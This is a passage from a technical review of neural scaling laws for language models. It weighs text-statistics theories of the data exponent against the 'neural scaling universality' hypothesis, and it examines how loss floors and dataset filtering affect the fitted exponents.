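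This agreement makes it likely that γ is a property of the text, at least at short range, although a weakness common to all the models would bias every estimate the same way. In practice, a forecaster must first train a good model on a large sample of the corpus to find γ, but the formula could then replace a series of runs at different data sizes.

### How well the predictions held up

The most detailed test uses the n-gram losses, each of which has its own learning curve. If the theory is right, these curves should all coincide once each is shifted by the predicted amounts. On TinyStories, a model should need 4^(2β), or about 11.5, times as much data to benefit from the 16th token back as from the 4th. The loss with 16 tokens of context should settle at a level lower than the loss with 4 by a factor of 4^γ, or about 1.6.

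The curves did coincide closely for GPT-2-style models on both corpora, and the match became visibly worse when the researchers changed β by more than its standard error. However, they judged the match by eye. For LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65 instead of 0.88, even though β describes the corpus and should not depend on the architecture. With γ unchanged, a β of 0.65 would also imply an α_D of 0.25, but the overall learning curve of these models was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues did not explain this discrepancy.

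The other main test compares the predicted α_D with the slope of the overall loss. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with several maximum context lengths, took the lowest loss any of them reached at each amount of data, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. The table gives 95% intervals for fits to the first 5, 8 and 12 points of this curve. The predicted ranges are plus or minus one standard error.

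| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted α_D | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | no data |

The agreement is good for a formula with no parameters fitted to the learning curves. On TinyStories, however, the slope became shallower as the fit included more data, and with 12 points the measured interval barely overlapped the prediction.

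The evidence that the two corpora have different exponents is weaker than the evidence for the formula. The predicted exponents differ by 0.044, about 1.6 times their combined standard error. The measured intervals are clearly separate for the first 5 or 8 points, but the TinyStories interval for 12 points overlaps the WikiText interval for 8.

Cagnetta and colleagues also checked the condition that models learn quickly within their horizon. For each context length up to 12 tokens, they used only training sets at least ten times larger than the threshold for that length, where a longer horizon could no longer help. In a GPT-2-style model trained on TinyStories, the remaining loss fell with an exponent δ above 0.185 at every length. The result supports the formula for the nearest dozen tokens, but it comes from one corpus and one kind of model.

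### The role of the floor

The derivation concerns the reducible loss, L − E, but Cagnetta and colleagues do not report subtracting a floor from the overall learning curves. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss, and estimated γ in the same way from the whole n-gram loss. The fitted exponents are therefore those of the reducible loss only if the floor is negligible.

Irreducible loss makes the fitted line less steep. If half of the loss is irreducible over the fitted range, a 1% fall in the reducible part lowers the whole loss by only 0.5%, and the fitted exponent is half the true one. This would flatten the learning curve and lower the estimate of γ. If the two fits cover the same range of losses, it reduces both exponents by the same factor, and γ/(2β) still matches the slope of the learning curve. The test can therefore succeed even if neither exponent describes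 the reducible loss.

Forecasts depend heavily on the size of the floor. If half of the loss on TinyStories were irreducible, the true α_D would be about 0.37, and halving the reducible loss would take 6.5 times the data instead of 42. A floor would explain why the slope on TinyStories is shallower at larger data sizes, but limits on context length could also explain it. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the whole loss, so their data exponent of 0.095 is a fairer comparison for the two predictions than the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.367.

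Not subtracting a floor from the overall loss also weakens the evidence that the condition on δ holds. The researchers subtracted a fitted floor from each n-gram curve when they measured δ, but they compared the result with 0.185, which was fitted without a floor. If the floor of the overall loss is large, δ has to exceed an exponent higher than 0.185, so the margin is smaller than it appears.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, reply that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 fit early training, but that the loss curve is steeper later, with an exponent near one third. They suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. But their own fits include a loss floor, which could explain some of the gap between these exponents, as well as the difference between the corpora. If the true exponent were one third on both corpora, a slope of 0.185 on TinyStories would mean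 that about 56% of the loss was reducible over the fitted range, and a slope of 0.141 on WikiText would mean that about 42% was.

Lufkin and colleagues use a measure of context that avoids the problem. Instead of the loss at one context length, they take the improvement from doubling the context:

H_n − H_2n = constant × n^(−γ)

The floor E cancels in the subtraction, so γ is the slope of a straight line whatever E is. Measured on long documents with Qwen and Llama models, this improvement followed a power law over a wide range of lengths. Repeating the measurement on TinyStories and WikiText would show whether the published values of γ are too low.

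### Longer contexts

The horizons in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. With the measured β, a thousandfold increase in data would make them 40 to 50 times longer, perhaps a thousand tokens or more. The forecast then depends on whether γ and β keep the same values at those distances, and the broken power law on WikiText shows that β can change.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of several trained models depends on context length, up to about 10,000 characters, or more than 2,000 tokens. On C4 web pages, the loss kept falling over the whole range, but much more slowly than extrapolating from shorter contexts would predict. On poetry, it seemed to level off. A slower decline would lower α_D if β stayed the same.

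It may not stay the same, because Scheibner and colleagues also found that correlations fade very slowly at long range. On C4, the mutual information between two characters falls as the distance to the power −0.12. Mutual information is proportional to the square of a weak correlation, so this corresponds to a β of only about 0.06. This figure is for characters, so it cannot simply replace the β for tokens. But with a β this low, extending the horizon tenfold would require only about 30% more data. The horizon would soon stop limiting the loss, and the speed of learning within it would matter more. Scheibner and colleagues saw some sign of this in a model they trained. Its loss at short contexts quickly approached its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more gradually.

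A benefit from distant text also doesn't prove that particular distant words depend on one another. Scheibner and colleagues point out that a long passage may reveal more about something all its parts share, such as a topic. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline at long contexts mainly to uncertainty about the grammar that produced the text. On either account, a longer context helps because the model learns about the document as it reads. The pairwise correlations in β might then be a poor guide to how much training data a model needs to learn to do this.

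### A derivation from Zipf's law

Dębowski instead derives a power law in data starting from word frequencies, without requiring correlations to fade with distance. He illustrates this with the Santa Fe process, an artificial source that works like Hutter's stream of labelled items. Each token gives the number k of a fact and the fact's value. The number is drawn from a Zipf distribution, with frequencies proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and the value is a 0 or 1 fixed in advance by a coin flip.

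The number of different facts mentioned in D tokens then grows as D^(1/(1+a)), a relationship linguists call Heaps' law when it describes vocabulary. If a is 0.5, a text eight times as long mentions four times as many facts. Each fact adds one unpredictable bit the first time it appears and nothing afterwards, so the extra information in the text also grows as D^(1/(1+a)), which is Hilberg's hypothesis with γ = a/(1+a).

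In the last step, Dębowski compares a trained model with an ideal predictor that remembers all D tokens of the training text. The ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty above the floor falls as D^(−γ), and a model that has learned only from those tokens cannot do better. A similar argument about how much information the parameters can store gives a limit for model size:

α_D ≤ γ and α_N ≤ γ/(1 − γ)

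For the Santa Fe process with independently chosen facts, both limits are equalities and give the exponents derived by Hutter and by Michaud and colleagues. The limits also follow from Hilberg's hypothesis for much more general sources.

The two derivations are compatible. Dębowski's ideal predictor can use all D tokens as context, but a model in the other theory can use only the last D^(1/(2β)) of them. This limit changes the exponent from γ to γ/(2β), which is lower when β is above one half, as it is on both corpora. The mechanisms are quite different. In the Santa Fe process, a model's loss falls as a power law while it memorises facts, even though it would gain nothing from context once it had memorised them all. Cagnetta and colleagues call this construction highly stylised and doubt that it captures the long-range structure of language. Dębowski accepts that it is not a literal model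 of text, but replies that his derivation shows power-law correlations are unnecessary.

The limits conflict with some measured exponents. If γ is 0.2, the value from compression, α_D can be at most 0.2 and α_N at most 0.25, but the exponents in both Chinchilla fits are higher. If compute is proportional to N × D, halving the reducible loss under these limits takes at least 512 times the compute, compared with 91 or 49 times in the Chinchilla fits.

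One possible explanation is that the true value of γ is higher than 0.2. Lufkin and colleagues note that the compression study kept the context short and tracked how the algorithm improved as it processed more text, so it did not measure the benefit of longer context. Another is that the limits are asymptotic and may not apply at the scale of the Chinchilla runs. Dębowski adds that a parameter count is an imperfect measure of how much information a network stores, which makes the limit on α_N the harder of the two to test.

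## The case that model and training fix the exponents

Liu and Gore, both at MIT, argue that today's language models all share the same exponents, and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. They call this neural scaling universality, after a term from physics, where very different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition.

If this hypothesis is right, forecasters need only one compute exponent, 1/6, and halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute on any ordinary corpus. The hypothesis builds on three earlier papers, which derive power laws from how models turn scores into probabilities, from model width and from model depth.

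### Learning to make sharp predictions

In its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so a token that scores 5 points more than another is about 148 times as probable. A model can therefore make confident predictions only if its scores are far apart.

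Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, argued that spreading the scores out becomes slower and slower, at a rate that gives the loss a fixed exponent. Let σ be the standard deviation of the model's scores, and suppose that one token is nearly always the right answer. A model that already ranks the tokens correctly loses very little on most inputs. Its loss comes mainly from near-ties, where the top two scores are within a point or so of each other. The share of inputs with near-ties shrinks as 1/σ, so

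L − E ≈ constant / σ

Gradient descent increases σ at a rate proportional to the slope of this curve, which is 1/σ². Doubling σ therefore takes eight times as much training, and

σ ∝ τ^(1/3), so L − E ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With a constant learning rate, τ is proportional to the number of steps. The derivation uses only the shape of softmax and cross-entropy near a confident prediction, so it does not depend on how often different tokens occur.

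Liu and colleagues tested the law on a one-layer student network with 32 inputs and 128 outputs, which learned to imitate a teacher of the same shape. The student's loss fell almost exponentially when the teacher's probabilities were fairly even, but followed a power law with an exponent of about 1/3 when they were sharply peaked. The exponent was the same when the researchers gave the data a power-law structure, added layers, or trained a small network to classify handwritten digits.

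The law applies only while the student's scores are well spread out but much less so than the teacher's. For language models, Liu and colleagues estimate that this range starts at a σ of about 4.55 and that the ideal predictor's σ is at least 6.87. If the ideal σ is close to that minimum, the range is narrow, because only 3.4 times as much training would raise σ from 4.55 to 6.87. However, the estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and real scores may not.

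Real models follow the law over a longer stretch. Pythia is a family of eight language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Liu and Gore fitted four of these models with a free exponent and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The curves for different model sizes also coincided once the researchers subtracted a separate constant from each.

The mechanism is less certain than the exponent. In the Pythia models, σ stopped growing partway through training, but the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in their small network when they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. They think the weights were improving in direction instead of size, a case their derivation does not cover.

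### More features than dimensions

A language model represents each token as a list of w numbers, where w is the model's width. A model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and probably many other concepts. It can do this only by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

When the directions that represent features overlap, a feature that is present also slightly activates others that are not, which causes errors. For two random directions in w dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/w. Since the loss grows with the square of a small error, doubling the width w should halve the part of the loss that comes from overlap.

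In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this effect in a small network trained to compress a long list of features into w numbers and then reconstruct the list. They shrank or stretched the weights during training to control how much the features overlapped, without changing the data.

With little overlap, the network represented the most common features well and ignored the rest, much as in the quantization model. Its loss depended on the total frequency of the ignored features. If frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, with feature k's frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), the loss fell as w^(−a). Other distributions did not produce clean power laws.

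When features overlapped strongly, the network represented all of them, and the loss fell roughly as 1/w whether feature frequencies declined exponentially, linearly or as a power law. Very uneven frequencies still changed the exponent, which was approximately the larger of 1 and 2a. Only about w²/2 features can have directions whose overlaps stay near the minimum, and the total frequency of the rest falls as w^(−2a). Liu and colleagues found this rule by experiment and cannot predict exactly where the exponent starts to change.

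Token frequencies in text correspond to an *a* near zero, where the exponent should be 1. In four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps in the output layer fell roughly as 1/w, and the loss fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. But the wider models in these families usually also have more layers, so the exponent does not measure the effect of width alone. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that these measurements do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It recommends testing whether interference between features predicts how the loss changes with width or feature frequencies.

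### Layers that average out errors

A transformer passes each token's list of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which adds a correction. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways extra layers could help. Each new layer might handle a higher level of abstraction, as the experiments with hierarchical grammars might suggest. Extra layers might divide a smooth path from input to output into finer steps. Or the layers might all compute noisy versions of much the same correction, so that their errors partly cancel.

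The last possibility works like averaging repeated measurements. If h layers each supply 1/h of the correction, with independent errors, the total error shrinks as 1/√h and the loss as 1/h. If the layers instead follow a smooth path, the error typically shrinks as h^(−3/2) and the loss as h^(−3), so doubling the number of layers would cut the depth penalty to an eighth instead of a half.

To reproduce both cases, Liu and colleagues trained students with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When the teacher used the same weights in every layer, which produces a smooth path, the exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. When each of the teacher's layers had its own random weights, the exponent was about 1. But a teacher with a smooth path and sharply peaked outputs also gave an exponent near 1, which they attribute to unfinished training. An exponent of 1 is therefore not enough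 evidence that layers are averaging.

In the Pythia models, most of the middle layers rotate a token's representation by similar small angles, and these angles are roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. The corrections made by successive layers are also nearly uncorrelated, which fits the idea that layers average their estimates better than the idea that they follow a smooth path.

These findings count against the idea that every added layer handles a new level of abstraction, but layers could still form groups with different functions. When the researchers traced how a Pythia model completes a sentence about the Space Needle's location, one group of layers seemed to retrieve facts about the landmark, and a later group seemed to select Seattle. Extra layers might enlarge such groups without adding new ones.

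### From three power laws to a compute exponent

Liu and Gore add the three penalties together:

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_w/w + c_h/h

If every run makes a single pass over the text with the same learning rate and batch size, D is proportional to τ. The first penalty then falls as D^(−1/3), so α_D is 1/3.

For model size, a transformer has roughly N = 12w²h parameters. Minimising the width and depth penalties at a fixed N gives the best shape:

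w/h = c_w / (2c_h)

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion, which makes N proportional to w³. Both penalties then fall as N^(−1/3), so α_N is also 1/3. Combining the two exponents in the usual way gives

α_C = (1/3 × 1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/6

At the compute-optimal point, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth, whatever the coefficients are.

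In this theory, better data or a better architecture can still have the same effect as multiplying compute by a large factor, but that factor stays constant as compute grows. Changing the exponents would require changing the mechanisms that produce them. Liu and colleagues suggest designing models that do not choose from the whole vocabulary at once, or finding optimisers that are better at rotating weights.

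### Fits to three families of models

Liu and Gore compared their formula with losses from Pythia, the Chinchilla experiments and Farseer, a separately developed family with 404 published runs. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor.

The fitted curves match the data well, but this is a weak test of the exponents, because a change in the floor can offset an error in an exponent. At Chinchilla's size and token count, their fit gives a loss of 1.95 with a floor of 1.76. The refitted standard formula gives 1.97, with slightly larger exponents and a floor of 1.82.

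Fits with free exponents are more informative. The Chinchilla experiments appear twice in the table because both the depth paper and the position paper fitted them.

| Fit | Width exponent | Depth exponent | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chinchilla, about 200 runs | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | not fitted | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | not fitted | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
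| Farseer, 324 runs | not fitted | not fitted | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

All the values are close to the predictions, which is impressive for theories based on such small networks. But the stated errors are probably too small, since the two estimates of α_D from the Chinchilla experiments differ by several times those errors. With the Farseer exponents, halving the reducible loss would take about 73 times the compute instead of 64. Barkeshli and colleagues found more variation when they fitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size. Most of their data exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6, and the average was 0.41.

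Liu and Gore also left out some runs because their formula applies only to well-trained models. They dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, choosing the cutoffs that gave the most precise coefficients. This is defensible, but it removes the runs most likely to show a different exponent.

The evidence for separate width and depth laws is even more limited. For Pythia, the two coefficients and the floor come from only six models. Farseer always increased width and depth in proportion, so its runs cannot be used to separate their effects. Only the Chinchilla runs provide estimates of both exponents, and the depth exponent is highly uncertain.

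The support for the compute exponent depends on these fits. Liu and Gore used curves that assumed exponents of 1/3 to find the best model size for each compute budget, then fitted the resulting losses with the exponent fixed at 1/6. None of the fits compares the same model on different kinds of text, which the claim about data requires.

### Exponents that change with the data

Barkeshli and colleagues did make that comparison, on a small scale, and α_N fell from 0.98 for bigram text to 0.50 for real web text. All their models here had two layers and grew only in width, so the width exponent must also have roughly halved. The superposition theory does not obviously explain this if the features are tokens, because the two kinds of text have nearly the same token frequencies.

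The data exponent varied less, from 0.55 to 0.41. This smaller variation is closer to what universality predicts, though both values are above 1/3. Defenders of universality could reply that bigram text is too unpredictable for the one-third law to apply, and that two-layer models are too small to show the eventual exponents.

The results on hierarchical grammars are harder to reconcile with this view. In the 16-symbol grammar, an ideal predictor's loss is at most 0.24 nats, so the correct predictions are sharply peaked. If training always left a penalty that fell as τ^(−1/3), that penalty would eventually dominate any that fell faster, and no data exponent could stay above 1/3. Yet the predicted exponents for this grammar are 1/2 for transformers and 1 for convolutional networks, and the measured curves for grammars of this kind followed the predictions. The τ^(−1/3) penalty may have been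 too small to notice in those runs, in which case it did not set their exponents.

### Early and late training

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest a narrower kind of universality, in which a broad class of deep architectures may share an exponent on any given corpus, but the exponent differs between corpora. Both groups therefore expect most architecture changes to affect only the coefficients, and they disagree mainly about what happens when the text changes.

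| | Text statistics | Neural scaling universality |
|---|---|---|
| α_D on TinyStories | 0.185 | 1/3 |
| α_D on WikiText | 0.141 | 1/3 |
| Fall in reducible loss from 1,000 times the data | 3.6-fold and 2.6-fold | 10-fold |
| What limits progress | The amount of distinct text | The number of training steps |

The last row matters to developers who run out of new text. If the number of steps is the limit, they could keep lowering the loss by training on the same text again, as Liu and Gore suggest. Repetition should help much less if the text-statistics theory is right, because it cannot reveal correlations that are too weak to detect in the corpus.

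Liu and Gore propose that both theories are correct, but at different stages of training. Early on, the model's predictions are fairly flat, softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies.

One problem with this proposal is that a penalty with an exponent of 0.185 shrinks more slowly than one with an exponent of 1/3, so it should eventually dominate. Sharper predictions do not help a model detect correlations that require more training data. The one-third law could take over only if the prediction horizon stopped limiting the loss, perhaps because correlations fade more slowly at long distances.

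Subtracting a floor might also raise the text-statistics exponents above 1/3, which would make the one-third penalty the slower of the two after all. The experiments also differ, since Cagnetta and colleagues mostly made many passes over a fixed corpus, whereas the one-third law describes progress during a single pass.

A direct test would be to train the same model, with the same learning rates and batch size, on several corpora with very different values of γ/(2β). Training would have to continue until the predictions were sharply peaked. If universality holds, the late exponents should all be close to 1/3, but if the text sets the exponents, they should differ as the formula predicts.

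The test would also need an independent estimate of the floor, which text sampled from existing language models could provide. The model that generates the text assigns a probability to every token it produces, and the average negative logarithm of these probabilities estimates the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues trained on such text but estimated the floors from their fitted curves. Repeating the runs with less text and the same number of steps would show whether distinct text or training steps set the limit.

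## Training the same kind of model on different real datasets

Several research groups have trained one family of models on different real corpora, and their results bear on the dispute between the text-statistics theory and universality. Researchers can score the models in two ways, each with a drawback. If they test each model on held-out text from its own corpus, one model may have a higher loss simply because its text is harder to predict. If they test every model on the same text, the losses are comparable, but they also depend on how closely each training corpus resembles the test text.

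A mismatch raises the floor. With unlimited data and parameters, a model trained on corpus P would reproduce P's probabilities, and its loss on test text Q would be

E = entropy of Q + KL(Q‖P)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting Q with P's probabilities. It is zero only when the two distributions match. If a developer filters computer code out of a corpus, the lowest achievable loss on code rises, and training on more of the remaining text will not lower it.

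### Early comparisons across domains

The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured in 2017 differ widely between domains:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent in data |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | Cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Language modelling, characters | Cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| German–English translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 |
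| Image classification | First guess wrong | 0.309 |
| Image classification | Cross-entropy | 0.35 |
| Image classification | All of the top five guesses wrong | 0.488 |

The architecture and the measure of error change along with the data, so these exponents can't be read as a ranking of datasets. The last three rows come from the same image classifiers, yet their exponents range from 0.31 to 0.49. The exponent also depends on whether the fit includes a constant for the error floor. For translation, models of a fixed size gave exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 in fits with a constant, while the best model at each data size gave 0.128 in a fit without one.

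The word and character language models make the best-controlled comparison, since both trained on the Billion Word corpus. Splitting the text into characters instead of words seems to have raised the exponent by about 40%, although the character models trained on much smaller parts of the corpus. Architecture is unlikely to explain the difference, because two quite different architectures gave almost exactly the same exponent on words.

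Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, removed one of the confounds by using transformers in all four domains they studied: images, video, paired images and text, and mathematical problems. In each domain, the loss followed a power law plus a constant. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the rest as the divergence between the model and the data. But each domain still had its own test data, so comparing the exponents for video and mathematics means comparing two different prediction problems. When they trained the image generators further as classifiers, classification error kept falling smoothly even after the loss on generating images had levelled off.

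### Translating one dataset's law into another's

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, compared text with text. They trained 88 models on each of six corpora, which included general web pages, mathematics and a corpus consisting entirely of code. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They then paired models with the same number of parameters and training tokens and plotted one corpus's loss against the other's. The pairs fell close to a curve of the form

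L₁ − E₁ = K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ

This is a loss-to-loss law. If κ is 1, the reducible losses on the two corpora stay in a fixed proportion, so the corpora have the same exponents and differ only in their coefficients and irreducible losses. Otherwise, every exponent for one corpus, including the compute exponent α_C, is κ times the corresponding exponent for the other.

Across all pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, with both extremes coming from the pairing of StarCoder, the code corpus, with SlimPajama, a general one. K varied much more, from 0.55 to 1.72. So most of the difference between these corpora lies in the coefficients, roughly as universality predicts, but the exponents still differ modestly, enough to matter for forecasting. If halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute on one corpus, it takes 31 times on a corpus with a κ of 1.13 and 83 times on one with a κ of 0.88. Brandfonbrener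 and colleagues found that forcing κ to be 1 made extrapolation substantially worse.

Each model in these comparisons predicted text from its own corpus, so a low K may only mean that the corpus is easier to predict. The estimates of κ also depend on the fitted floors, which the researchers suspect are the main reason when the curves predict poorly.

A developer who has already fitted a law with 88 models on one corpus can use this method to get a law for a second corpus from only eight new runs. The translated law explained about 99% of the variation in loss among all 88 models on the second corpus, nearly as much as a law fitted to all 88 directly. A separate law fitted to just the eight runs explained between 45% and 98%, depending on the corpus. The translated laws also stayed accurate for models with 3.3 billion parameters trained with 20 times the compute of any run in the fit.

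### What filtering does to the curve

In the largest study of this kind, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) built 23 datasets called QualityPajama from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Fourteen are filtered versions and nine contain text that a language model rewrote. They trained more than 2,000 Llama-style transformers, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on these datasets, each for a single pass. They tested every model on the same texts, which included held-out web text and a range of other sources such as books, court opinions and medical papers.

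The table lists the filters in order. The first selects pages by how predictable they are to a language model. The last two filters are alternatives, each applied to the text in the third row. PageRank scores a page by the links that lead to it. The final column is calculated from the two exponents.

| Filters applied | α_N | α_D | Floor E | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
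| Predictability only | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 300 times |
| Also offensive pages removed | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 230 times |
| Also malformed pages removed | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 340 times |
| Then only high-PageRank pages kept | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 750 times |
| Or exact duplicates removed | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 650 times |

Training on a different dataset changes every fitted value in the formula, in no consistent direction. Ardalani and colleagues concluded that changes to the data affect both exponents and coefficients, while changes to the architecture mainly affect coefficients. They also found that the fitted curves often cross, so the ranking of the datasets changes with scale.

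Part of this movement is an artefact of the formula. The coefficient A is the penalty for a model with one parameter, far smaller than any real model, so a steeper curve through the same measured losses must have a larger A. For a billion-parameter model, raising α_N from 0.34 to 0.44 leaves the penalty unchanged if A becomes eight times larger. Ardalani and colleagues observed that coefficients and exponents rise together across the filters, with rank correlations of 0.88 for model size and 0.96 for data, and interpreted this as a tension between two effects of the data. Imprecise estimates of the slope would produce the same correlation.

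The floors are a more serious problem. Values between 0.05 and 0.50 nats would mean that web text is almost perfectly predictable, whereas the floor in the Chinchilla fits is near 1.8. In an appendix, the researchers fitted 299 combinations of training set and test set and got a floor below 0.1 in 59% of them. Even when the test text came from the same source as the training text, the floor fell to zero unless the fit included models of at least 2 billion parameters and at least 5 billion training tokens.

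A floor that is too low makes the exponents too small. The rewriting experiments in the same paper, which used up to 200 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, give an idea of the size of this effect. In those experiments, natural Common Crawl text had a floor of 1.42 nats, an α_N of 0.38 and an α_D of 0.32. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss would take about 54 times the compute instead of 300 times. The two sets of runs used somewhat different test texts, but the gap between these two fits to natural web text is larger than any gap between filters in the table.

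Ardalani and colleagues checked whether the differences remained when the fit penalised implausible floors. The share of combinations with collapsed floors fell from 59% to 3%, and the filters remained visibly separated. This is reasonable evidence that filtering changes more than one component of the fitted law. It is weaker evidence of the size of the changes, because the penalty pulls the floor toward 5% of an entropy calculated from token frequencies, a fraction the researchers chose by experiment.

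### The savings from deduplication

In the study, removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well raised the reported saving to a factor of about 300. The hundredfold saving can't be explained just by the model learning nothing from exact duplicates, because removing them would then save only about 17% of the tokens.

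With the published constants, removing exact duplicates lowers the predicted loss by about 0.6 nats at the training compute of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of this, 0.45 nats, is the difference between floors of 0.50 and 0.05, neither of which is credible. Llama 3.1's compute is also roughly 20,000 times that of the largest run in the filtering experiments. Duplicates could raise the floor, since a model trained on them learns to expect certain pages too often, but these fits are not reliable enough to show by how much.

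The effect on the exponents is also unclear. In the fits above, removing exact duplicates lowers α_D from 0.171 to 0.156. In another table in the paper, α_D rises from 0.195 to 0.209, while α_N falls enough to leave α_C unchanged at 0.13. The cautious reading is that removing duplicates lowers the coefficient, the floor or both.

That other table also lists how steeply token frequencies fall with rank in each dataset, so it can be used to roughly test the theories based on Zipf's law. Across 12 filtered datasets, this steepness had almost no correlation with α_D (−0.005) and a weak negative one with α_N (−0.37). One dataset of low-PageRank pages and one with near-duplicates removed had nearly identical token frequencies, but their exponents imply that halving the reducible loss takes about 290 times the compute on the low-PageRank pages and 140 times on the deduplicated ones. The theory of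 Michaud and colleagues is about quanta, not tokens, so it could still hold. But token counts, like the gzip ratio, predict the exponents poorly.

### Whether better data favour larger models

*DeepSeek LLM* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) reported that better data shifted the best split of compute between parameters and tokens toward larger models. According to Ardalani and colleagues, the paper also speculated that differences in data contributed to the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann.

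QualityPajama's filters had the opposite effect, shifting the best use of extra compute away from larger models and toward more data. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.48 for text that had passed only the first filter, but as C^0.30 to C^0.34 after further filtering. At the compute of Llama 3.1, the best and worst cases differed 14-fold in model size and 182-fold in tokens per parameter.

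Under the loss-to-loss framework, the best split of compute between model size and training tokens should be the same for every corpus. If the loss on one corpus is an increasing function of the loss on another for every model size and token count, then the model size that minimises one loss at a given budget also minimises the other. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this a strong conclusion, and say that it holds roughly across their six corpora but may fail for others. An identical split would require the ratio between α_N and α_D to be the same for every corpus, but in the QualityPajama fits it ranges from 1.1 to 2.4.

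These results cannot all hold in general. "Better" data means something different in each case. It can be cleaner, less repetitive or more informative, and nothing suggests these have the same effect. The split between parameters and tokens also depends on a ratio of two fitted exponents, which shifts whenever the estimated loss floor is wrong. The loss-to-loss result seems the most trustworthy for ordinary corpora, because the paired models covered many combinations of size and data and the curve extrapolated well. But it conflicts with the finding by Luo and colleagues that training on code works best with more tokens per parameter.

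### One model, several test texts

Loss-to-loss curves can also show a single model's loss on one text against its loss on another, instead of pairing two models. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models trained on web pages with little code improved less and less on code as their loss on web pages fell. The curves ended well above the loss achievable by training on code directly, and this gap is the mismatch term in the floor.

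Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines the position of these curves. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different points in training), changing one factor at a time. Changing the training corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer usually moved it a little, and replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba hardly moved it. Model size, context length and the optimiser settings they tried made no visible difference.

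The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens. HellaSwag tests models on choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and MMLU consists of exam questions. For both, the loss is calculated on the correct answer only.

| Training corpus | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
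| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| The Pile, copyrighted text removed | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| The Pile, copyrighted text removed | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |

Changing the training corpus changes the loss on MMLU by up to about 3 nats, while changing the architecture changes it by at most 0.3 nats. The models trained on C4 are the worst on MMLU but the best on HellaSwag, so no corpus is best on both. The models were all evaluated on the same tests, so these differences don't come from differences in test data.

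The paper's subtitle says that data determine loss-to-loss scaling laws. These laws describe how one loss relates to another, and compute does not appear in the plots. An architecture that reached every loss with a tenth of the compute would lie on the same curve, but further along it at equal compute. The experiments show that data determine what a model with a given training loss is good at. They do not show that data determine how fast the loss falls as compute increases, and they don't separate the exponent from the coefficient and floor.

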